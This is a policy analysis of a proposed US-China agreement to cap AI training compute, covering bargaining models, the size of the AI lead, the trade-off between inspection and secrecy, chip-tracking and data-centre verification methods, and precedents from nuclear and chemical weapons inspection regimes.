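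Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat, so it signs no agreement. If new leadership or a political crisis in the rival country lowers that estimate towards 50 per cent, the government might gain from cooperating, and may take the risk if the agreement includes thorough monitoring. Vaynman calls this "risking". In "hedging", states that trust each other begin to have doubts and replace an informal understanding with a written one, for which light reporting is enough.

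Vaynman's opening example is the treaty of December 1987 that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Three months before the signing, President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran-Contra scandal meant for American policy. Vaynman argues that this uncertainty on both sides probably helped bring about the treaty.

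The treaties of 1922 and 1963 fit the argument less well, because deeply suspicious governments signed both without providing for inspectors. They could do so because outsiders can see a battleship under construction and detect an explosion in the atmosphere. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing, so a compute agreement looks more like the missile treaty. If Vaynman is right, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could make an agreement possible, but only one with extensive monitoring.

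### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and a joint American and British assessment placed it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. That figure is less certain, because CAISI had to estimate K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. By late November the gap might have been as large as nine months, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

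Other reports describe American and Chinese models as nearly equal. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. These results are compatible with an American lead of several months, because a model can win at one kind of coding and trail elsewhere, and a few percentage points on a test may represent half a year of work.

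A lead in months also depends on what the follower can copy. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, a wider gap than the one between the two countries as a whole. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that lead through distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones. They would have less to copy if American companies slowed down, so ChinaTalk expects limits on American compute to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) likewise argues that the gap that matters is the one that would remain after a slowdown.

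Political and industry figures draw different conclusions from the same numbers. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Trump's reason for refusing to slow down, "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*), amounts to a very high W and a very low L. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities to give safety work time to keep up, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). But he also thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

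Nobody has settled how large a lead the United States would need before it felt safe slowing down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington and got no clear answer, except that a larger lead always seemed better. A larger lead makes it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but it also raises the American chance of winning. Under the acceptance rule in the example, if that chance rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the risk must reach 27 per cent, rather than 17, before the leader accepts a binding deal. Export controls meant to give Washington the confidence to slow down could therefore make it less interested in a treaty.

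### Promising restraint instead

A leading state could also try to make defeat less frightening for the other side. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) worry that foreign governments might attack the United States to stop it from acquiring AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. The United States could reduce that danger by showing convincingly that it would never use AI to threaten their survival.

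Under the acceptance rule, such a promise raises L for the follower. If China believed that losing was worth 60 instead of 20, it would value a race without catastrophe at 68 instead of 36. It would have less reason to start a war over AI or to sign a treaty, so the leader could end up with a safer race and no limits.

Patell and Guest give two reasons for a rival to doubt the promise. First, a government that had gained overwhelming superiority could break its word with little consequence, because other states could no longer punish it. Second, the government's intentions could change. Another president might take over, or the same one might become more aggressive once domination looked possible.

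Spending money on reassurance does not solve this, because an aggressive government would gladly spend as much to avoid an attack until it was strong enough. Patell and Guest find more promise in costs that a government recovers only if it keeps its word, such as assets in escrow that it forfeits if it uses AI to threaten a rival's survival. Even these costs might be too small compared with the gains from dominance. A stronger guarantee would be AI systems that are unable to help subjugate another country, or that would refuse to. But the rival would also need to know that no other powerful system existed, which might require tracking large amounts of compute inside the United States. Restraint would then need much of the same inspection as a treaty.

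A leading state can reassure its rivals more easily if they are unsure whether such dominance is possible, or expect it to be temporary. Patell and Guest think that modest steps could then be enough to prevent a war. The leader's promises are also easier to believe while other states can still punish it for breaking them, which is a reason to bargain before the lead becomes overwhelming.

### The price of waiting

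Waiting may also make an agreement harder to carry out. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI proposal, assumes a ban on training AI with more than a certain amount of compute and asks what would make it unworkable.

Limits on compute would become harder to enforce as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to 60 each year. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters, and eventually a single consumer chip might be enough to train a dangerous model. Chip smuggling and training spread across many sites would also make enforcement harder.

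The creation of a dangerous model would be an even greater setback, because inspectors would then have to control the running of AI systems as well as their training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte of storage, and a developer has no known way to prove to another government that it has deleted every copy.

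Barnett rates most of these changes as difficult or almost impossible to reverse, but considers a government's refusal to admit inspectors reversible. A president can change his mind quickly, but by then the agreement he refused may no longer be feasible. In the rule, delay lowers D. If D fell from 70 to 50 in the example, the leader would hold out until the risk of catastrophe reached about 40 per cent.

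Delay could also make a leading state more willing to accept limits, since an alarming incident might raise its estimate of the danger, as the missile crisis did. Barnett concedes that nobody can tell in advance when the point of no return will come, and argues for acting early because of this. A sceptical government could reply that, without a visible deadline, one more year of waiting never looks decisive. For that reason, Barnett's immediate recommendations are fairly modest: tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor their use, and exchanging information with rivals.

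### Staging that protects both sides

Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead under their agreement. They also describe a six-stage path that could soften the loss, as a hypothetical example rather than a recommendation.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; begin tracking chips and declare limited data |
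| 2 | Exchange confidential yearly reports on important AI systems and the locations of data centres; announce large training runs in advance |
| 3 | Negotiate limits; test methods of verifying what chips are doing |
| 4 | Put the agreement into force, including a ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
| 5 | Use the time to work on the safety and social problems of superintelligence |
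| 6 | Apply the solutions and develop superintelligence safely |

This order protects the leader because American companies could keep training at full speed through the first three stages. The United States would give up its lead only after its own experts had seen that verification works. The follower also gets some protection, because both sides make disclosures and these leave out algorithms and trained models.

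China would still face a version of the Soviet problem of 1946, because Washington could withdraw after the third stage with its lead intact and a better knowledge of Chinese data centres. If this knowledge cut China's chance of winning from 20 to 10 per cent, a race without catastrophe would, in the example, be worth 28 to China instead of 36, a loss of 8. A completed deal would bring a gain of 34, so China should take part if it thought the United States had at least a 19 per cent chance of completing it. If disclosure helped the United States to attack those sites, it would harm China far more, and China would need to be much more confident that the United States would complete the deal.

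Once the agreement is in force, the burden shifts towards the leader. Monitoring would start on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, then extend to sites with more than 1,000 by day 10, those with more than 100 by day 100, and clusters as small as 16 within two years. Scher and colleagues chose this order because large clusters are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Most of the largest sites are American, so the United States would expose most of its hardware at once, while chips smuggled into China in small lots would come under monitoring last. American negotiators might want to tie each cut in their own country's training to a matching step in Chinese registration, much as the navies of 1922 scrapped their ships over the same period.

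The leader would also lose less if the limits could loosen later. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the compute limit. This would let both governments resume development if the danger turned out to be manageable. But companies that expected the limits to end could spend the pause preparing to expand, and if Chinese companies prepared better, the United States would have a smaller lead after the agreement than when it signed.

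## What inspection of data centres would reveal

A government that capped its AI training would want proof that its rival had done the same. Satellites could provide only part of that proof, so inspectors would have to go inside data centres. But they may also learn things there that would help the rival win the AI race or attack the site. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off. They think it is a better explanation than fear of cheating for why arms control is rare, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can always let inspectors in.

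### A model of the trade-off

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A monitors state B, which might secretly arm. In each round, A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to accept, and whether to spend money on arming. If B succeeds in arming, it becomes stronger and can demand a larger share. A can respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. In an agreement on compute, "arming" would mean secretly training a system above the agreed limit. Both sides could do that, and Coe and Vaynman show in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

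A deal without inspectors works only if

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)**

The right-hand side is what B can expect to gain by cheating for one round. The attempt subtracts k from B's payoff and succeeds with probability λ. Success gives B a position worth W, compared with V if A catches it and the deal collapses. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts gains that arrive a round later.

The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. S is the surplus, the amount the two states save together by having a deal, and it is the most A can offer B for complying without ending up worse off than with no deal. B loses this reward if A discovers the cheating. A discovers it if the arming succeeds, because B then reveals its new strength to bargain with it, or if the arming fails and A detects the attempt, which A does with probability τ.

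Suppose δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 2 and W − V = 9. The right-hand side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.755. The left-hand side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, which equals 0.755 when τ is about 0.33. A therefore needs no inspectors if its own satellites and spies would catch at least one attempt in three.

Now suppose they would catch only one attempt in five, so B admits inspectors and τ rises to 0.5. The inspectors also learn where B is vulnerable, so A would do better in a conflict and B would do worse. Better information lets A fight with lower total losses, so a deal saves less and S falls to 1. B would be weaker after a collapse, so W − V rises to 11. The left-hand side is then 0.95 × 0.55 × 1 = 0.52 and the right-hand side is 0.95. B would cheat, and A, knowing this, would not sign. With these values, A would have to detect more than 99 per cent of attempts.

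A deal with inspectors must also meet a second condition, because each state has a new way to break it. A can attack, or start an arms race, using what its inspectors have learned. B can expel the inspectors and arm openly. The deal survives only if

**1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)**

Here X is what a conflict is worth to A while B is open to inspection, and V is B's position after it expels the inspectors. The 1 is the value of the current round, which the two states have already divided. The right-hand side is the value of everything in dispute over all rounds, which is 20 in this example. If the left-hand side is larger, no division can satisfy both states.

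To check this condition, suppose a conflict without inspectors is worth 10 to A and 8 to B, and W is 17. With intrusive inspection, a conflict is worth 13 to A and 6 to B, which gives the S of 1 and the W − V of 11 used above. The left-hand side is then 1 + 0.95 × 13 − 0.1 + 0.95 × (1.7 + 7.2) = 21.7, so the deal fails this condition as well. The table adds a third case, in which inspectors detect more and learn less.

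| | Satellites and spies only | Inspectors who learn a lot | Inspectors who learn little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a conflict to A and B | 10 and 8 | 13 and 6 | 11 and 7.5 |
| Chance of detection (τ) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| What B risks by cheating | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| What B gains by cheating | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Second condition (at most 20) | Does not apply | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| Is a deal possible? | No | No | Yes |

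These numbers hold only if the two states would otherwise enter an arms race or go to war. If A instead let B arm, the only waste would be B's spending, about 0.7 in this example, so S could not be as high as 2.

If inspection revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat and even if detection were imperfect. In the model, refusing to admit inspectors is also weak evidence of guilt. Without a deal, B refuses them even when everyone knows it is arming, because admitting them would only weaken it in a conflict.

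The assumption that a state has reason to show off a new weapon fits AI badly. A state that had secretly trained a powerful AI system might prefer to use it quietly, for instance to break into foreign networks. Cheating would then be at least as tempting as in the model, and A would have to rely more on detection.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three sets of negotiations, including those over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Almost all the obstruction took place at presidential palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes but also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated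 earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their claim about inspection is more convincing than their claim about the war, because Washington had spent years trying to overthrow Saddam and a clean report might not have changed its mind.

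Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Inspection was feasible, since Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament after 1919 and even French officials admitted that the system had worked. Britain refused inspection at home because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers especially feared France finding out, because Britain had promised to help defend it against Germany. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

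States hide weakness as well as strength. Outside estimates of China's AI compute may be wrong by a factor of ten, and the Chinese government could see some value in keeping them inaccurate.

In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could count from outside. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964. The SALT I agreement of 1972 succeeded, according to Coe and Vaynman, because satellites had improved enough to replace inspectors. Intermediate-range missiles were harder because they were small and mobile. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspection largely to hide incompetence. Part of the eventual solution was a sensor at a missile plant that showed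 whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Engineers working on AI verification are trying to build a similar sensor for data centres.

The three cases cover almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. They show convincingly that governments worried about the trade-off. It is harder to tell how often the trade-off decided the outcome, since hostile governments had other reasons to refuse. Vaynman herself later explained the success of SALT I differently, arguing with Volpe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that the missiles had changed. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in silos and space rockets had become larger and visibly different, so American analysts could tell them apart without visiting.

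### Technologies that armies and companies share

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies, asking whether outsiders can tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses look alike, and they will see more than they should if the technology is in use everywhere.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
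|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with few problems | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fall there, and talks on banning them failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Inspectors could in principle have settled such questions, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures this required would be an unacceptable risk.

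Nuclear plants are as ambiguous as data centres, because the same machines can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. But they are separate from other industries, and inspecting them reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no wider military objection.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. Their study does not directly test this, because it leaves out components such as microprocessors, so AI chips are not among the 24 technologies it covers. They also had military applications in mind, such as an AI system whose purpose is hidden in its code. A cap on large training runs could cover both military and civilian projects, and inspectors would then only have to tell training from other computing.

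Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1930s, a ban on all motor vehicles, which would have made limits on mechanised armies easy to verify but done huge damage to the economy. A cap on all large training runs would do much less damage, but it would still stop companies from building products that threaten nobody.

AI's wide use remains a problem. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors could verify a ban on producing bomb material at a few large plants, but would have to visit many military bases to verify a ban on turning it into bombs. Training a frontier model is more like producing the material. Running a finished model takes only a few chips and is more like making the bombs. An agreement about training therefore faces a milder trade-off than one about how armies use AI.

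### What an inspector could learn

The most valuable secret in a frontier data centre is the model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copied them would have the finished system without paying to train it. An inspector who only counted servers would never see the weights. Checking a training run in detail, however, might require access to its code, data and intermediate results, which could help a rival catch up.

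Cloud data centres also serve many companies at once, so detailed records would reveal the customers and how much computing each buys. If a centre also does work for the armed forces or intelligence agencies, the records could show when that work increases, which might warn a rival of an operation. A visitor who walks through the site can learn which transformer, cooling pump or network link would shut it down if it failed. Satellite pictures show the cooling equipment on the roof but not what depends on it.

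Inspection carries different risks for the United States and China. Coe and Vaynman expect a milder trade-off where private companies run the sites and a free press already reports on them. This describes the United States, where building permits and company filings reveal a good deal. Chinese analysts can already read these, while American analysts would need inspectors to learn as much about China. In the Cold War, the same imbalance led Washington to favour inspection and Moscow to resist it. But American companies have the best models, so the United States would lose more if inspectors stole model weights.

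Inspectors would not need to learn all this to verify a cap on training. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), they must confirm that the computing a state declares is what it claims to be, that known data centres do nothing else, and that no large stock of chips is hidden elsewhere. In principle, they could do this without reading the weights, identifying a customer or learning how to sabotage the site.

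### Showing where the chips are

The least technical method is a register that inspectors check in person. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could begin immediately, and the inspectors would not need to see code or data. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres.

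A register works best for chips not yet made. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. A register would reveal little about how a state uses its chips. But an honest Chinese declaration would have to include smuggled chips, and American officials could use the declaration to find the smugglers.

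Chips can also help prove their location. A server at a known place sends a coded challenge, and the chip answers with a signature made from a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves the chip is within a certain distance. The method does not reveal the exact address or the data on the chip, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

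Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The chips covered so far are about half a per cent of the world's frontier chips. The Chip Security Act, proposed in Congress, would require some form of location check for chip exports. The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told one of its sponsors that they could meet them, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports.

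Catching smugglers is easier than catching a government. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key and then fake its location. It proposes identifying each chip by tiny physical differences instead, which worked in up to 100 per cent of cases, but only in small tests. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged in September 2026 that location checks were affordable and would produce useful leads, but had significant shortcomings. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* adds that a tracking system would itself be a target for hackers.

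The existing tool also reports to only one government. China would be very unlikely to accept a system that gave the US Commerce Department the location of its chips. CSET suggests that a trusted third party should run the servers, but the same department would certify that party. An agreement between rivals would need servers that both sides could check.

### Showing that no large training run is under way

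Data centre operators already measure electricity use. Large AI training runs draw high, steady power, but so do climate simulations and other scientific computing. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms. Software that combines power use with network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but the operators in those tests were not trying to disguise it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such measurements alone would catch a determined state.

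Limiting the connections between chips would give inspectors less to interpret. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to everything outside. The slow links could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger amount of data chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing the code. This would require only small changes to existing equipment, but improvements in training are making the method less effective. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, at ordinary internet speeds.

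A third method resembles a financial audit. The operator declares every job its chips have run, and the inspectors choose a small sample to rerun. If the results match, the inspectors add up the declared work and check that the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden training run. The jobs contain weights and code, so both sides would have to trust the computers that rerun them. Baker and colleagues list building such computers as work still to be done. AI programs also do not always give exactly the same result twice, and a cheat could hide information in the small differences.

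*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to collect evidence for such an audit. A device would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute hashes of all traffic, which are short codes that change completely if anyone alters the original data. The inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they could pick some and ask for the original data to be sent to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to them. If an operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it.

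The operator would be protected too, because a passive splitter in the optical fibre would let it see everything that reached the inspectors and confirm that only hashes left the building. The device is only a design so far, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would not directly stop a secret training run. It would make it hard to send the results out through the cables, but guards and cameras would still have to stop anyone from carrying out a disk.

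### Building the inspector into the chip

According to Coe and Vaynman, a third party could get around the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state has complied. Rivals seldom trust anyone that much, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gave them good reason not to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this job to a machine.

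They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor, through which all data and instructions would pass. This processor could count operations across thousands of chips and sign a statement that a model took fewer than a certain number to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone opened the case, it would erase the keys that make its statements believable. The design would be public, so that every government could look for hidden functions. (The same hardware could also let other states switch chips off, which a veto state might find more alarming than inspection.)

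Some of the components exist: Nvidia's H100 chips can already run a program in a protected area and prove which program they ran. Ansari noted in April 2026 that this did not yet work across several chips, and frontier training uses many thousands. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version within two years and then add it to existing chips. In 2026, Ansari still rated the approach as needing research and development.

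Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which found that no single technique could reliably rule out sabotage by a highly capable state during design or manufacture. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so China would have to trust American hardware to produce evidence about Chinese secrets. The United States would have to trust Huawei's chips in the same way. Attaching separate devices to the cables avoids some of this need for trust, because each side can build and check its own.

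### Whether a veto state would find this safe enough

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could catch what the others missed: features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect the technical layers to remain easy to evade until much more research is done. The human layers need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower who reports on a secret government project risks prison in any of the five veto states.

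Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, because physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. This is right as engineering, but physical access is what a government worried about espionage is least willing to give. Among the methods ready for use in late 2026, those that reveal little, such as registers and power readings, also prove little, while those that prove more, such as inspectors who stay in the building, reveal a great deal. The methods that might achieve the better detection and lower exposure in the table's third column are still designs, laboratory tests or parts of unfinished systems.

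A veto state could reasonably accept a register of new chips and a limit on the number of very large campuses now, because these would expose little that satellites and company records do not. Like the naval limits of 1922, such an agreement could shift competition to whatever it left unlimited, in this case smaller sites. A cap on training would require much deeper access. Before accepting that, Washington or Beijing would probably want its own engineers to spend months trying to cheat the monitoring devices, perhaps at a civilian data centre with no valuable models. These tests would cost little compared with a single frontier campus.

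Even perfect devices would work only where somebody had installed them. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring known sites and new chips is feasible, and expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, it could be hidden in more buildings, including some on military bases. Hashes and sealed processors cannot show that a building contains no chips. Inspectors would have to go inside, where they might see other things the government wants to keep secret.

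## Inspection terms the veto states have accepted and refused

The five veto states' willingness to admit inspectors to buildings that might hold other secrets has varied with the weapon. They let nuclear inspectors into a few civilian sites that they volunteered themselves. They signed a chemical weapons treaty that allows inspections almost anywhere at short notice. In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection system for biological weapons.

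### Nuclear sites by invitation

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets the five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 keep their nuclear weapons. The same five hold vetoes in the Security Council. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, they can expect help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate on disarmament.

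The NPT does not oblige the five veto states to admit inspectors, and in 1967 this exemption nearly kept some of the most important prospective members out of the treaty. Japan and the non-nuclear countries of the European Community feared that inspections would disrupt their plants and leak their industrial secrets, while their American and British competitors would face neither problem. On 2 December President Johnson offered to open every American nuclear activity to inspection except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. According to the official history printed with the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, the two offers were instrumental in persuading the doubters.

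All five veto states now have nuclear inspection agreements known as voluntary-offer safeguards. These were meant to ease fears of commercial disadvantage, according to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR. Inspections under them do not check whether the United States is making nuclear bombs, which the NPT allows.

The American agreement, which took effect in December 1980, lets the IAEA choose sites from a list that the government writes, either for inspection or only for reports on their nuclear material. When a company applies to build a nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nominates the plant for the list, federal agencies check it for links to national security, and Congress reviews the result before the State Department sends it to the IAEA, according to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*. Once the IAEA chooses a site, the government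 has 45 days to supply design information and leaves out anything classified. It can object to individual inspectors, and NRC staff accompany those who come.

The United States can withdraw what it has offered for inspection in two ways. Article 34 lets it remove a site from the list at any time, normally with advance notice but in exceptional circumstances without any. Article 12 lets it move nuclear material from an inspected site to an unlisted one, which could be a weapons plant. It has to tell the IAEA beforehand, and safeguards end when the material leaves. The IAEA allowed for such withdrawals in its findings for 2024, concluding that material at the selected sites in the five countries had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards in a way the agreements permit.

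Inspectors visit few sites in the five veto states. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* lists the sites that were under safeguards in each state in 2024. It also compares the states' additional protocols, which are later agreements that give the IAEA more information and, in some cases, "complementary access" to more places.

| Veto state | Sites under IAEA safeguards in 2024 | Complementary access |
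|---|---|---|
| China | One power reactor, one enrichment plant | None |
| France | One fuel fabrication plant, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant | Limited |
| Russia | One store | None |
| United Kingdom | One enrichment plant, two stores | Limited |
| United States | One store | Similar to that in non-nuclear countries |

These ten sites compare with more than 1,300 that the IAEA inspected worldwide that year. The United States has put about 300 sites on its list. Inspectors have made more than 700 visits since 1981, but to only about 20 of those sites, according to *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*. As of December 2020, the IAEA had not picked an NRC-licensed plant for inspection in ten years.

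These numbers are low because the IAEA chose to limit inspections, not because the United States obstructed them. When the IAEA worked out its inspection system around 1970, the United States and Britain had as many eligible sites as all the countries without nuclear weapons combined. Inspecting every American and British site would have doubled the safeguards budget with little benefit, because both countries could lawfully make bombs anyway. The IAEA adopted Australia's proposal to carry out full inspections only at plants that were technically advanced or commercially sensitive.

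Inspectors did visit some valuable sites. From 1983 to 1985, they had a limited right to enter the centrifuge halls of a new American enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, without warning, until the government cancelled the project. In the 1990s the United States also opened to inspectors stores of uranium and plutonium that its armed forces no longer needed. A veto state will evidently show inspectors advanced technology if it can choose the site and later end their access.

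### Equal duties on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all members, and the five veto states accepted the same duty as every other member to declare and destroy any they had. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the convention under an Executive Council of 41 members, none of which has a veto. In its first 17 years, the OPCW conducted more than 5,000 inspections in 86 countries.

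These were mostly visits to sites that governments had declared. For undeclared sites the convention provides the challenge inspection, which any member can request against any other. *Article IX*, as printed on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, and an annex to the treaty set out the procedure:

1. The accusing government sends its request to the Executive Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time, with the information behind its suspicion. It can ask the accused for an explanation first, which is due within ten days, but it does not have to.
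2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Three quarters of all its members must vote to do so, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused cannot vote.
3. The Director-General tells the accused government at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border. Only inspectors specially designated for challenge inspections may take part. The accuser can propose an observer, and if the accused turns the observer away, the final report records the refusal.
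4. Inspectors secure the site and monitor vehicles leaving it while the two sides negotiate over its boundary and over what the team may see. The accused government must let them in no later than 108 hours after they arrive in the country.
5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it.
6. The inspectors report what they found and how well the government cooperated. The report goes to every member, and the Council considers whether anyone broke the convention. If it finds that the accuser abused the procedure, it can consider charging that government some of the cost.

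The voting rule in the second step works in the opposite way to a veto. Stopping the inspection takes 31 votes, three quarters of the Council's 41 members. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and any nine of them can prevent the Council from stopping the inspection by not voting against it.

A government could hardly have accepted this without some way to protect its other secrets. The convention therefore allows "managed access". The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present, or let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of opening them all. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means. It may not use measures meant to protect national security to hide a violation.

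The United States gave itself much more protection at home. The Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved the convention in 1997, and the law Congress passed the next year to implement it lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security interests. Such a refusal would be legal under American law but would probably breach the convention, because Article IX obliges every member to permit a challenge inspection. Samples also may not leave the United States for analysis. If a site's owner withholds consent, the government needs a criminal search warrant, so an American judge would have to decide whether a foreign government's suspicion amounted to probable cause.

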